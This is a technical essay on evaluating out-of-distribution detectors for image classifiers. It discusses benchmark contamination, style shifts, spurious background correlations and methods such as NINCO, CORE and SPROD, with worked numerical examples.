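The clearest way to test whether a detector reacts to new features is to add a new object to an image without removing a familiar one. Dietterich and Guyer predict that a detector based on the maximum logit will miss the new object, because the familiar object still activates all of its usual features and keeps the logit high.

Suppose an iguana activates none of the four features in the classifier of cats and trucks. If the iguana is next to a cat and the network keeps only each feature's strongest response across the picture, the cat logit is still 6. Many networks average the responses over the picture instead. If the cat fills one half and the iguana the other, the cat's features fall to 1.5 each, the logit falls to 3 and the confidence is 0.998. A blank wall in place of the iguana would give the same numbers, so even this small drop doesn't show that the classifier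 detected the iguana.

Two familiar objects, like the cat and dog in one basket, can lower the classifier's confidence more than a cat and an unfamiliar iguana do, so low confidence is a poor guide to unknown objects in crowded scenes. A street photograph with several known classes could trigger a false alarm, while one with a single car and an unfamiliar vehicle could go unflagged.

None of Dietterich and Guyer's experiments measured how often this happens. For the PASCAL tests they removed every photograph with more than one object, and they left out people and chairs because these often appear with other things. That was sensible for a test that needs one label per image, but the AUROC of 0.671 therefore comes from simpler scenes than a street camera would record. Scores that use the residual might react to a new object beside a familiar one if the new object added unusual features. The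 sets Wang and colleagues used were meant to contain no known classes, so their results don't test this.

Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding the objects first and scoring each one separately. In the example, a crop of the iguana alone has all four features at 0, which gives a logit of 0 and a confidence of 0.5, so a threshold would easily reject it. Finding the objects then becomes the difficult step, because a program trained to find only cats and trucks may never mark the iguana as an object.

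They therefore propose training a detector for interesting image content of any kind. If it marks a region that activates few learned features, the region may contain something new. Such a system would still recognise novelty partly by the absence of learned features, but it would have separate evidence that something is there. The half-hidden cat would remain a problem, because a paw sticking out from behind a curtain is also an interesting region that activates few learned features.

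## What do scores on out-of-distribution tests measure?

A detection benchmark combines two sets of images. One contains ordinary test images of the known classes, which count as familiar. The other usually comes from a different dataset, whose classes are not on the classifier's list, and every image in it counts as novel.

The familiar and novel images may differ in more than their classes. Suppose the familiar images are colour photographs of cats and dogs, and the novel ones are charcoal drawings of rabbits. A program that measures only how colourful a picture is would have an AUROC of 1. If the styles were swapped, its AUROC would be 0. Neither score measures the program's ability to recognise that rabbits are new.

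Some real test sets have been almost this easy. Zhang and colleagues excluded LSUN-R and TIN-R from their OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark because obvious image artifacts make detection trivial. Other differences are harder to see and take a lot of work to remove.

### Keeping the appearance the same

The ImageNet-OOD study by Yang and colleagues tests how well detectors work when the classes are new but the photographs look much like the familiar ones. Its 637 new classes contain 31,807 images from the same database as the known classes. The researchers removed look-alike classes and every class that contains a known class or belongs to one. For example, they removed "frozen dessert" because it includes ice cream, a known class. They also removed all living things because the database sorts them inconsistently. Its "herbivore" class, for instance, contains pictures of cattle, a known class, but its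 hierarchy doesn't connect the two.

They tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. Five use scores already mentioned: confidence, maximum logit, energy, ViM and Mahalanobis distance. Of the other four, Max-Cosine compares the direction of the features with that of each class's weights. ReAct caps unusually large activations before computing the logits, and ASH-B sets most activations to zero. KNN measures the distance to nearby training images in feature space.

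The table gives each detector's average AUROC on ImageNet-OOD and on OpenImage-O, which comes from a different photo collection.

| Score | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| Maximum logit | 0.879 | 0.805 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.799 |
| Max-Cosine | 0.858 | 0.807 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 |
| ASH-B | 0.901 | 0.795 |
| ReAct | 0.827 | 0.634 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.760 | 0.648 |
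| KNN | 0.760 | 0.593 |

On OpenImage-O, ASH-B beat confidence by 0.055 and ViM beat it by 0.043. On ImageNet-OOD, both gains disappeared, and the largest gain by any detector was 0.009. In a separate test with one ResNet-50, OpenMax, the method Bendale and Boult proposed, also gained less on ImageNet-OOD (0.010) than on OpenImage-O (0.034).

To find out why, Yang and colleagues looked at the images on which the newer detectors disagreed most with the classifier's confidence. ViM tended to give low scores to pictures that look like textures, and ASH-B to pictures that look like text. OpenImage-O seems to contain more such pictures. A detector can therefore do well on OpenImage-O partly by rejecting these pictures, whether or not the object in them is new.

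The classes may also explain some of the difference, since ImageNet-OOD has no living things. All 13 networks were convolutional, so the averages are weak evidence about transformers. Still, these detectors were meant to find new classes in general, and they lost nearly all of their advantage over confidence when the photographs came from the same source.

### A drawing of a known object against a photograph of a new one

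The study also compared the two kinds of shift directly. A drawing of a cat may get a lower score than a photograph of a new object simply because it is further from the training photographs. To allow for this, Yang and colleagues used another network's features to measure how far each image was from the closest ImageNet-1K photograph. They divided ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups by this distance, and did the same with the renditions in ImageNet-R. For each group they calculated how well a ResNet-50's scores separated it from ordinary ImageNet photographs, and then fitted a line to each dataset:

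$$\text{AUROC} = \alpha + \beta \times \text{distance}$$

With energy as the score, the 95% confidence interval for $\alpha$ was 0.850 to 0.874 on ImageNet-R and 0.755 to 0.779 on ImageNet-OOD. The two intervals didn't overlap for ViM or ReAct either, but they did when the score was the classifier's confidence. The three newer detectors therefore reacted more strongly to a change of style than to a new class at a similar distance.

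$\alpha$ is a little awkward as a statistic because it is the predicted AUROC at a distance of zero. If the two lines have different slopes, the gap at ordinary distances could be larger or smaller than the difference in $\alpha$. But Yang and colleagues also report that the newer detectors were clearly better at flagging ImageNet-R images at similar distances, so the conclusion doesn't depend on $\alpha$ alone. It also depends on the network used to measure the distances, because another network might have matched the images differently.

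One photograph of an ostrich shows the effect in miniature. The ResNet-50 labelled it correctly with a confidence near 100%, and all four scores ranked it above 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. Yang and colleagues then zoomed in on the bird. The label stayed the same and the confidence only fell to 98%, but the other scores fell much further:

| Score | ImageNet-OOD images ranked below the zoomed ostrich |
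|---|---|
| Confidence | 95.3% |
| Energy | 83.7% |
| ViM | 61.6% |
| ReAct | 61.4% |

A zoom that lowered all the logits by the same amount would have this effect, since it would reduce the energy score but not the confidence. One photograph can't show how common such drops are, so whole datasets are more informative. For each detector, Yang and colleagues set the threshold that rejects 75% of ImageNet-OOD and counted how many correctly labelled images it would also reject. Thresholds on confidence rejected 18% of these images among ordinary photographs and 42% in ImageNet-R, while thresholds on ViM rejected 22% and 69%. When all sketches of known classes counted as familiar, as in full-spectrum detection, all nine detectors had an AUROC below 0.5 against ImageNet-OOD.

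### Networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights has no known classes, so its scores should not separate familiar images from novel ones. Yang and colleagues used this as a check by applying seven detectors to five untrained ResNet-50s and comparing ordinary ImageNet photographs with three other kinds of image.

Heavily blurred photographs scored as novel, with AUROCs above 0.5. Photographs with added noise scored as more familiar than the originals, and ImageNet-R images tended to as well. Only ImageNet-OOD had AUROCs of about 0.5. Results were similar for two other convolutional designs, except for ViM on one of them.

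This is probably because random weights still respond to contrast and fine detail. Blur removes fine detail and noise adds it, so they push the scores in opposite directions. A trained network also receives these signals, so when it flags a blurred photograph, part of its success may come from the image's contrast or level of detail rather than from anything the network learned.

The claim that every detector should score 0.5 here is too strict, though. ViM uses statistics from the ImageNet training images even when the network's weights are random, so it still has a standard for what is familiar. A method like this could legitimately tell blurred photographs from sharp ones. The check is more convincing for confidence and energy, which use no such statistics. It also supports the design of ImageNet-OOD, since differences in contrast or detail apparently don't distinguish its images from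 ImageNet's.

### Known objects among the unknown

A detector can also lose points for being right. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the common OOD test sets for ImageNet-1K and found known classes in all of them:

| Test set | Images that show a known class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
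| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

With samples of 400, the larger shares could be off by about five percentage points. Some of the errors come from the choice of classes. Places, a collection of scenes, has a class "hayfield", while "hay" is one of the 1,000 known classes. Other errors come from individual images. Pictures of table knives often include a plate, and the stripes in Textures often belong to a zebra, both of which are known classes. Some of the ResNet-50's high confidence on the striped images was therefore probably correct.

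These mistakes penalise better classifiers. One photograph shows a pole, which is a known object, beside an empty desert road. A vision transformer recognised the pole with high confidence, and the benchmark counted this as a failure to reject an unknown image. A weaker ResNet-50 had low confidence in every class, which counted as a success.

They also limit how well any detector can do. If a share $q$ of the "novel" images show known objects, and these score like ordinary familiar images, a perfect detector has

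$$\text{AUROC} = (1-q)\times 1 + q \times 0.5 = 1 - \frac{q}{2}$$

For SSB-hard, which Vaze and colleagues built from classes closely related to the known ones, this gives a limit of 0.79. For Species, a perfect detector would have an FPR95 of about 54%, because the threshold has to accept 95% of the known objects. The real limits are somewhat less strict, since a known object in the background often gets a lower score than one in plain view, but a detector that benefits from this is missing the object. When Bitterwolf and colleagues applied a strong detector to Species, more than 85% of the images counted as wrongly accepted contained a known class.

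Removing the contaminated images also changed the comparison between detectors. With a vision transformer, the FPR95 of both confidence and Mahalanobis distance fell substantially on four popular test sets, and it fell further for Mahalanobis distance on each one. The hidden objects had made the advantage of Mahalanobis distance look smaller than it was.

ImageNet-O has an additional problem because its makers selected images that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence. This puts confidence at a disadvantage as a score and favours images that actually show a known class. The set is still in use. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes it as a valuable benchmark and lists it alongside ImageNet-OOD and a cleaner set called NINCO.

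Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement called NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects". They inspected every image themselves, with a classifier's five most likely labels on screen as a reminder of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They discarded any image in which an object from any of those classes was even partly visible, and any they were unsure about, which left 5,879 images in 64 other classes.

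The results by class are more informative than the average. The best detector overall, a vision transformer with Mahalanobis distance, accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals at the FPR95 threshold, mostly as sea lions. It also accepted 84% of the donuts, which it confused with bagels. Fur seals can be told apart from sea lions by appearance, since a similar network trained with "fur seal" as a class labelled 92% of them correctly, but the detector used a network whose classes did not include fur seals.

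The same paper tested detectors on 17 kinds of simple artificial image, such as plain black, white or grey ones, which a broken camera might produce. Some detectors that did well on photographs failed badly on these. With a ConvNeXt network trained only on ImageNet-1K, ViM and Mahalanobis distance accepted every black, white and grey image, while confidence accepted none. Each of these two distance-based detectors failed several of the 17 tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. A good score on new objects is therefore poor evidence that a detector will reject an image with no object in it.

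### Familiar images with low scores

So far the problems have been with the novel images. But an AUROC compares pairs, so a detector can improve it just as well by raising the scores of familiar images. Yang and colleagues used this to find out where the maximum logit gets its small advantage on ImageNet-OOD. If the classifier labels a share $a$ of the familiar images correctly, the AUROC splits into two parts:

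$$\text{AUROC} = a\,A_{\text{correct}} + (1-a)\,A_{\text{wrong}}$$

Here $A_{\text{correct}}$ is the AUROC for correctly labelled familiar images against the novel ones, and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ is the same for mislabelled familiar images.

| Comparison | Confidence | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled against novel | 0.869 | 0.863 | 0.854 |
| Mislabelled against novel | 0.547 | 0.618 | 0.624 |
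| Correctly labelled against mislabelled | 0.864 | 0.777 | 0.762 |

The maximum logit was slightly worse than confidence at separating novel images from familiar ones that the classifier labelled correctly. Its advantage came entirely from giving higher scores to familiar images that the classifier got wrong. Since the classifier's accuracy was 77%, the small loss and the larger gain add up to an improvement of about 0.01, roughly what the study found.

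This may suit someone who wants to find new classes, because a mislabelled cat still belongs to a familiar class, but it would not suit someone who wants to catch wrong labels. When the mislabelled images also counted as images to reject, the order of the two detectors reversed on the same photographs, with an AUROC of 0.869 for confidence and 0.841 for the maximum logit.

Many low scores on familiar images are justified. For example, Li and colleagues compared crowded ImageNet photographs with ImageNet-OOD, and the AUROC was only about 0.6. Human annotators had found more than one valid label for each of the crowded photographs. All five networks in the test, including a very large one with internet-scale pre-training, were much less certain about these photographs than about other familiar ones.

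A perfect OOD detector would accept all of these photographs. But if a photograph contains two known objects, the classifier isn't making a mistake when it assigns a confidence of 0.5 to each.

The share of ambiguous photographs also affects the overall score. Suppose that three in ten familiar photographs are ambiguous, with an AUROC of 0.6, and the rest have an AUROC of 0.88, which gives an overall AUROC of 0.80. Replacing the ambiguous photographs with pictures of single objects would raise it to 0.88 without any change to the detector or the novel images.

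Wrong labels in the training set can lower familiar scores too. If one in ten cat photographs is labelled "dog", and the network cannot memorise which ones, it minimises the cross-entropy loss by giving "cat" a probability of 0.9 for every cat photograph. An ordinary cat then ranks below a fox that the network classifies with a confidence of 0.95. Wrong labels in a test set can make correct answers look like mistakes. If a cat photograph is labelled "dog" and the classifier answers "cat" with a confidence of 0.99, a failure-detection test would penalise the high score.

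### Near and far detection since 2023

Benchmarks usually report near and far OOD images separately, but the meaning of these terms has changed. In the first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), near images differ only in class, while far images also look obviously different. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues instead grouped the test sets by how hard they were for existing detectors, so near images are harder to detect partly by definition. Their near group consists of SSB-hard and NINCO, and their far group consists of iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O.

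The table shows AUROC for one ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, so all the detectors worked from the same features and logits.

| Score | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Maximum logit | 0.765 | 0.896 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| KNN | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ViM | 0.721 | 0.927 |
| ReAct | 0.774 | 0.937 |
| ASH | 0.782 | 0.957 |

ASH, the best detector on both groups, outperformed confidence by 0.105 on far images but only by 0.022 on near ones. ViM did better than confidence on far images and worse on near ones. We would expect this pattern if much of the progress had come from detecting unusual appearances. Contamination in SSB-hard, which makes up half of the near group, may exaggerate the pattern. If the known objects hidden in SSB-hard scored like ordinary known objects, even a perfect detector would average only about 0.90 on near images.

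The ranking also changes with the dataset. With a small network trained on CIFAR-10, ASH had an AUROC of 0.753 on near images, well below the 0.880 for plain confidence.

Those results are from 2023, and near detection has improved since then. In 2025, Zöngür and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.842 with their combined detector, also using a ResNet-50, which is higher than any near result in the table. The two studies are comparable only to the extent that they used the same images and trained weights.

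Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, combine two signals that other detectors tend to mix. They split an image's features into a part that points along the weights $w_c$ of the predicted class and a remainder:

$$f_\perp(x) = f(x) - \frac{w_c^\top f(x)}{\lVert w_c \rVert^2}\, w_c$$

The remainder has no effect on the logit of class $c$, but Yang, Kim and Bahk found that it tends to point in a typical direction for real members of a class. They estimate this direction from about 13 training images per class. Their score puts the remainder's cosine similarity with that direction and the negative energy on the same scale, then adds them. ViM's residual is only a length, and the standard for it is the same for every class.

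CORE was compared with 16 other detectors. The table gives average AUROC over eight OOD test sets for three ImageNet networks. MDS++ scales all feature vectors to the same length before computing Mahalanobis distance.

| Score | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.788 | 0.799 | 0.850 |
| Energy | 0.820 | 0.793 | 0.840 |
| Maximum logit | 0.822 | 0.804 | 0.852 |
| KNN | 0.730 | 0.448 | 0.836 |
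| Mahalanobis | 0.636 | 0.772 | 0.879 |
| MDS++ | 0.825 | 0.841 | 0.893 |

Mahalanobis distance was the worst of these scores with the ResNet-50 but the second best with Swin-B. With the ViT-B/16, KNN fell below chance and ASH, the best score in the earlier table, dropped to near chance. Yang, Kim and Bahk explain that ASH relies on most activations being close to zero, which is true of many convolutional networks but not of transformers.

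Across these three networks and two smaller ones trained on CIFAR-100, CORE had an average AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.836 for MDS++ and 0.792 for confidence. It ranked first in three of the five settings. The improvement is modest, and CORE's developers made the comparison themselves. The average also combines near and far images, so it doesn't show which kind CORE detects better.

The choice of metric can also change which score ranks higher. With the ViT-B/16, energy had a slightly lower AUROC than confidence but a better FPR95 (60.7% versus 68.2%, where lower is better). Reporting only one metric could therefore make either score look better, depending on the metric chosen.

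### What a fair test holds fixed

A comparison between detectors should use one set of trained weights. When Zhang and colleagues switched to a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, the near AUROC of ASH rose from 0.782 to 0.822. This gain is nearly twice ASH's original lead over confidence. If someone tested a new score on the AugMix network and copied the other results from older papers, the new score's apparent advantage would include the gain from better training.

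The network's earlier training also has to exclude the new classes. Li and colleagues found that networks first trained on ImageNet-21K had much higher AUROC on ImageNet-OOD than networks without that training, but almost the same accuracy. ImageNet-OOD comes from the same database as ImageNet-21K, so these networks had probably already seen the supposedly unknown classes with their labels.

Many detectors have settings that someone must choose, such as the share of activations to remove. Some earlier papers chose them using the test images themselves, which makes the results too optimistic. Zhang and colleagues instead use a separate set of out-of-distribution images, with classes that do not appear in the test. They also found that in the first version of OpenOOD, the outliers used for training shared classes with the test images, which turned novelty detection into ordinary classification.

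The familiar and novel images should come from the same source and differ only in their classes. Testing an untrained network on them is an easy way to check this. If its confidence or energy already separates the two collections, a trained network's success may have the same cause. But an AUROC of 0.5 from the untrained network does not prove that the collections match in appearance, because training can make a network sensitive to differences in style that an untrained network does not detect.

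People also have to look at the images, since no program can reliably remove all the known objects from an OOD set. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that automatic filtering would need a detector that had already solved the problem. Researchers should then report results separately for correctly labelled, mislabelled and ambiguous familiar images, and for each new class. A detector that accepted 98% of the fur seals and 20% of every other class in NINCO would have an average of 21%, and readers could not tell from that average that it missed nearly every seal.

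With existing test sets, researchers must choose between some of these controls. ImageNet-OOD takes its images from the same source as the familiar photographs but includes no living things. NINCO has many animals, but most of its classes come from a nature website, and Yang and colleagues warn that a different source can introduce hidden changes in appearance. The evidence for a detector would be much stronger if it clearly outperformed confidence on both test sets, with the same network and settings, than if it did so on only one.

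## Which experiment separates a shortcut from a failure to notice novelty?

A benchmark score shows how often a classifier accepts unknown objects, but not why. Suppose a classifier of cats and dogs labels a fox on a sofa "cat" with a confidence of 0.98. The mistake could come from the sofa, if most of its training cats lay on sofas, or from the fox's pointed ears. Both explanations fit this one picture, so an experiment has to vary the object and the background separately to distinguish them.

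### Objects and backgrounds in every combination

*Systematic Generalisation with Group Invariant Predictions* (Ahmed, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) describes two tests of this kind. One shows a known object with a background or colour that belonged to another object in training, and the other shows a novel object with a background or colour familiar from training. The two-by-two table below builds on this idea but does not come from any one paper.

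| | Familiar background | Unfamiliar background |
|---|---|---|
| Known object | Cat on a sofa | Cat on snow |
| Novel object | Teapot or fox on a sofa | Teapot or fox on snow |

The bottom row needs two objects because a teapot has none of the core features of a cat or a dog, while a fox has a cat's pointed ears.

Three idealised classifiers show what each combination can reveal. The background classifier computes its cat logit as sofa minus grass, and the core-feature classifier computes it as pointed ears minus long muzzle. In both, the dog logit is the negative of the cat logit, and a fully present feature has the value 3. Both reject a picture if their confidence is below 0.9. The novelty-aware classifier also uses core features, but it has a further check that rejects everything except cats and dogs. The fox has the value 3 for pointed ears and 1 for long muzzle.

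| Picture | Background classifier | Core-feature classifier | Novelty-aware classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat on a sofa | "cat", 0.998 | "cat", 0.998 | "cat" |
| Cat on snow | rejects, 0.5 | "cat", 0.998 | "cat" |
| Teapot on a sofa | "cat", 0.998 | rejects, 0.5 | rejects |
| Teapot on snow | rejects, 0.5 | rejects, 0.5 | rejects |
| Fox on a sofa | "cat", 0.998 | "cat", 0.982 | rejects |
| Fox on snow | rejects, 0.5 | "cat", 0.982 | rejects |

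An ordinary test set consists mostly of cats on sofas and dogs on grass, and all three classifiers get these right. The teapot on snow doesn't distinguish the classifiers either. Many standard OOD images also show a new object in a new setting, so a classifier that has learned nothing about cats can do well on them.

The background classifier fails on both the cat on snow and the teapot on a sofa. The core-feature classifier passes both tests, although it cannot recognise novelty and rejects the teapot only because a teapot has no ears or muzzle. Only a novel object with core features of a known class can distinguish it from the novelty-aware classifier. The fox on snow is the best such test because only the core-feature classifier fails it, whereas on a sofa the background classifier fails too. Testing with a cat on snow and a fox on snow is enough to identify all three classifiers.

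A cat on grass tests for a shortcut better than a cat on snow. The background classifier labels the cat on grass "dog" with a confidence of 0.998, whereas low confidence on the cat on snow could be due to the picture being unusual in any way.

Real networks usually combine the cues. If a network weights the background and the core features equally, the cat on snow and the teapot on a sofa both get a confidence of 0.95, so no confidence threshold can accept the cat and reject the teapot.

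### Water without a bird

In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) tested novel images on both kinds of background. They trained ResNet-18 networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird and background. A correlation of 0.9 means 90% of the waterbirds are on water and 90% of the landbirds are on land. At 0.5, the background gives no information about the label.

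Their spurious OOD images were photographs of land or water without a bird. The ordinary OOD images were house numbers and two collections of other scenes. The table below shows their results with energy as the score, averaged over four runs, with standard deviations after the ±. The last column averages the three ordinary sets.

| Correlation | Accuracy on known birds | FPR95, spurious | AUROC, spurious | FPR95, ordinary |
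|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96.9% | 59.9% ± 12.4 | 0.885 | 19.2% |
| 0.7 | 96.6% | 74.2% ± 13.1 | 0.810 | 37.4% |
| 0.9 | 94.7% | 74.4% ± 12.5 | 0.798 | 51.3% |

For the spurious images, FPR95 rose by 14.5 points as the correlation increased from 0.5 to 0.9, but that is only about 1.6 standard errors with four runs at each level, and FPR95 hardly changed between 0.7 and 0.9. This is too little evidence to conclude, as Ming and colleagues do, that a stronger correlation severely worsens detection of these images.

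At 0.5, the background was useless for predicting the label, yet about 60% of the birdless scenes were still classified as familiar. Something other than the shortcut must therefore account for most of the failure, perhaps features that respond to natural scenery whether or not it predicts the label.

FPR95 rose by 32 points on the ordinary images, more than on the spurious ones. A pure background classifier would not behave like this, because it should have low scores on any unfamiliar background. A network that combines bird and background cues might. Its score falls when the cues conflict, as for a waterbird on land, so the threshold must be lower to accept 95% of the familiar images. If the test birds have the same mix as the training birds, one in ten is on the unusual background at a correlation of 0.9, too many to reject them all and still accept 95%.

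The labels are better evidence of a shortcut than FPR95. None of the scenes contained a bird, but on average the networks labelled 93.9% of the water scenes and 19.3% of the land scenes "waterbird", and the rest "landbird". A classifier that ignored backgrounds would use "waterbird" about equally often for both. The labels don't show how confident the networks were, though.

Placed in the two-by-two design, the results for a correlation of 0.7 leave several gaps:

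| | Familiar background | Unfamiliar background |
|---|---|---|
| Known object | 96.6% correct, all combinations of bird and background together | Not tested |
| Novel, no core features | 74.2% accepted | 37.4% accepted |
| Novel, shared core features | Not tested | Not tested |

Overall accuracy on known birds can hide mistakes on unusual combinations of bird and background, as group accuracies from other Waterbirds experiments show. Waterbirds is also a poor source for the bottom row, because any real bird belongs to one of its two classes. A novel object with core features would have to be something like a bat or a plastic duck.

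Ming and colleagues then compared scores on the same task. Besides the familiar scores, they used the Gram score, which measures whether features vary together as they did on the training images.

| Score | FPR95, ordinary | FPR95, spurious |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 47.5% | 74.7% |
| Energy | 37.4% | 74.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.8% | 69.4% |
| Gram | 0.7% | 58.3% |

Mahalanobis distance rejected more than 99% of ordinary OOD images, such as house numbers, but accepted about 69% of the land and water scenes without birds. Those scenes differ from the training photographs only in the missing bird, while house numbers differ in nearly every respect. If the method were tested only on ordinary OOD images, it would appear to have solved the problem.

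### Bald men and coloured digits

Ming and colleagues tested a shortcut other than background using CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs. The networks learned to separate grey hair from other hair colours, and 82.9% of the grey-haired people in the training set were men. The spurious OOD images showed bald men, who have the correlated cue of being male but no hair. FPR95 was 71.3% for these images and between 5.6% and 18.9% for the ordinary OOD sets. The networks labelled 86.5% of the bald men "grey hair".

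Ming and colleagues attribute this to gender, but age could explain it too. Grey hair and baldness both become more common as men get older, so a network that had learned to look for wrinkles would probably make the same mistake. Reducing the correlation with gender from 0.8 to 0.7 lowered FPR95 by only about one point. Bald men also may not count as novel in this task, since the other class is "not grey" and a bald man doesn't have grey hair.

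Coloured digits give much clearer evidence. The known classes were the digits 0 and 1, with each image on one of four background colours, and the spurious OOD images were other digits on the same colours. When all four colours were equally common for both digits, FPR95 was 5.4%. It rose to 13.5% when 70% of each digit's images had one of its two usual colours, and to 30.5% when 90% did. Both increases are large compared with the variation between runs.

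These images are also a closer parallel to the fox case than the birdless scenes are, because a 7 resembles a 1 and a 9 contains a loop like a 0. The network rejected nearly all such digits when colour was uninformative and accepted many more when colour predicted the label. So in this simple task, a shortcut damaged novelty detection even for objects that share some core features with familiar ones. But a 0 and a 1 are very easy to tell apart, so the result may not carry over to cats and foxes.

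### Why the shortcut can survive

Ming and colleagues also explain mathematically how a classifier can pass tests in several environments and still depend on the background. In their model, the label $y$ is either 1 or −1. Each picture has core features $z_{\text{inv}}$, which follow the same distribution in every environment, and background features $z_e$, whose distribution depends on the environment $e$:

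$$z_{\text{inv}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_{\text{inv}},\, \sigma_{\text{inv}}^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\, \sigma_e^2 I)$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ is a normal distribution, described by its mean and its spread. Requiring a classifier to work equally well in every environment doesn't rule out its use of the background if the environments are few. Suppose there are two, both with $\sigma_e = 1$, and their background means are (2, 1) and (1, 2). The sum of the two background features then averages 3 in both environments, so it predicts the label equally well in each. Ming and colleagues prove that such a combination always exists if there are no more environments than background features and the means are linearly independent.

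Write $p$ for the direction of this combination and $\beta$ for $p^\top\mu_e/\sigma_e^2$, which is the same in all environments. The best classifier that uses both the core features and this combination has the probability

$$P(y=1 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{2\mu_{\text{inv}}^\top z_{\text{inv}}}{\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2} + 2\beta\, p^\top z_e + \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\right)$$

where $\sigma(\cdot)$ is the logistic function, which turns a logit gap into a probability, and $\eta$ is the share of pictures with label 1. If a novel object has no core features of either class, the first term is zero. The background then determines the whole output, and a strong enough background can bring the confidence as close to 1 as one likes.

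The theorem only proves that such pictures exist, but we can also use the model to estimate how common they are. If $\beta$ and $\sigma_e$ are both 1 and the two labels are equally common, a confidence of at least 0.95 for label 1 requires $p^\top z_e$ to be at least 1.47. On the backgrounds of label 1, $p^\top z_e$ has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so about 32% of empty pictures with these backgrounds would reach that confidence.

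The same formula describes the fox if the background term is removed. Suppose a typical cat has a core term of 8 and the fox has a core term of 4. If the two labels are equally common, the classifier's confidence that the fox is a cat is $\sigma(4)$, or 0.982, whatever the background. The theorem by Ming and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the novel object has no evidence for either class.

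On Waterbirds at a correlation of 0.7, networks trained with five methods meant to find rules that hold across environments had an average FPR95 on spurious images of between 70.8% and 73.8%, compared with 74.2% for ordinary training. Group DRO did best, but its advantage of 3.4 points is small compared with the variation between runs.

### Making the exceptions count

*Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2023) argues that these methods failed partly because of how Ming and colleagues defined the environments. If all water pictures form one environment and all land pictures another, a classifier can do well in both by applying a different rule in each. Group DRO had a similar problem because its groups were defined only by background, so it could change how common water was but not how strongly water predicted a waterbird.

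Zhang and Ranganath instead weight each training picture by

$$w(y, z) = \frac{p(y)}{p(y \mid z)}$$

where $y$ is the label and $z$ the background. The formula gives a large weight to pictures whose label is rare for their background. Applied to the usual Waterbirds training set, it gives the following numbers:

| Training pictures | Number | Weight of each | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.78 | 2,729 |
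| Landbird on water | 184 | 5.18 | 953 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 14.7 | 825 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0.27 | 288 |

After weighting, waterbirds make up 23% of the pictures on each background, so the background no longer predicts the label. But 56 photographs now carry 17% of the total weight, so the network may still memorise them.

At a correlation of 0.7, reweighting raised the AUROC for spurious images from 0.821 to 0.869, using energy as the score and four runs each with and without reweighting. The difference is about two standard errors, so the improvement is probably real, though its size is uncertain. Zhang and Ranganath report that results on Waterbirds depend on the random seed used to generate the images. Still, this result is more encouraging than anything Ming and colleagues found with the other training methods.

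Reweighting is less suited to distance scores. A network's features can represent the background even when its labels don't depend on it, so a familiar lake can bring the features of a picture with no bird closer to those of the training images. Zhang and Ranganath therefore add a penalty for information about the background in the features, both overall and within each class. They combine it with reweighting because the penalty alone could also remove the features that identify a waterbird, which also predict a water background.

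The penalty generally improved detection with Mahalanobis distance, but not on coloured digits, and the results on CelebA at a correlation of 0.9 varied too much to show a benefit. It reduced the background information but did not eliminate it. It also made training computationally intensive, because a second model has to estimate the remaining information after every step.

Both methods require someone to know what the shortcut is, but the information need not be exact. Detection was about as good when Zhang and Ranganath used the outer border of each Waterbirds picture instead of the correct background label. Using the border should work for centred objects but would not help with a shortcut on the object itself.

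### Separate prototypes for unusual pictures

Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, look for the exceptions automatically. Their method, SPROD, works on the features of a trained network and doesn't change its weights:

1. It scales every training image's features to the same length and averages them by class. The average is the class's prototype.
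2. It labels each training image by the nearest prototype. Within each class, it then computes separate prototypes for the correctly labelled images and for each group of mistakes, such as waterbirds labelled "landbird".
3. It reassigns the images of each class to the nearest of that class's prototypes and computes the averages again.

The familiarity score is the negative distance to the nearest prototype. The mistakes in the second step are useful because a waterbird labelled "landbird" is probably on land.

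An invented example shows where the improvement can come from. Each picture has one feature for the bird and one for the background, and the example omits the scaling step. The bird feature is 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, and the background feature is 2 for water and −2 for land. If 90% of the birds are on their usual background, the first prototypes are (1, 1.6) and (−1, −1.6).

| Picture | Features | Distance to nearest prototype at first | Distance with SPROD |
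|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | (1, 2) | 0.40 | 0 |
| Waterbird on land | (1, −2) | 2.04 | 0 |
| Water without a bird | (0, 2) | 1.08 | 1.00 |

At first, the empty lake looks more familiar than the waterbird on land. SPROD reverses this order by moving a prototype to the birds on unusual backgrounds. The empty lake's distance hardly changes, so almost all of the gain comes from accepting these known objects. A novel object with a bird feature of 0.9 would still be only 0.1 from a prototype on the same background.

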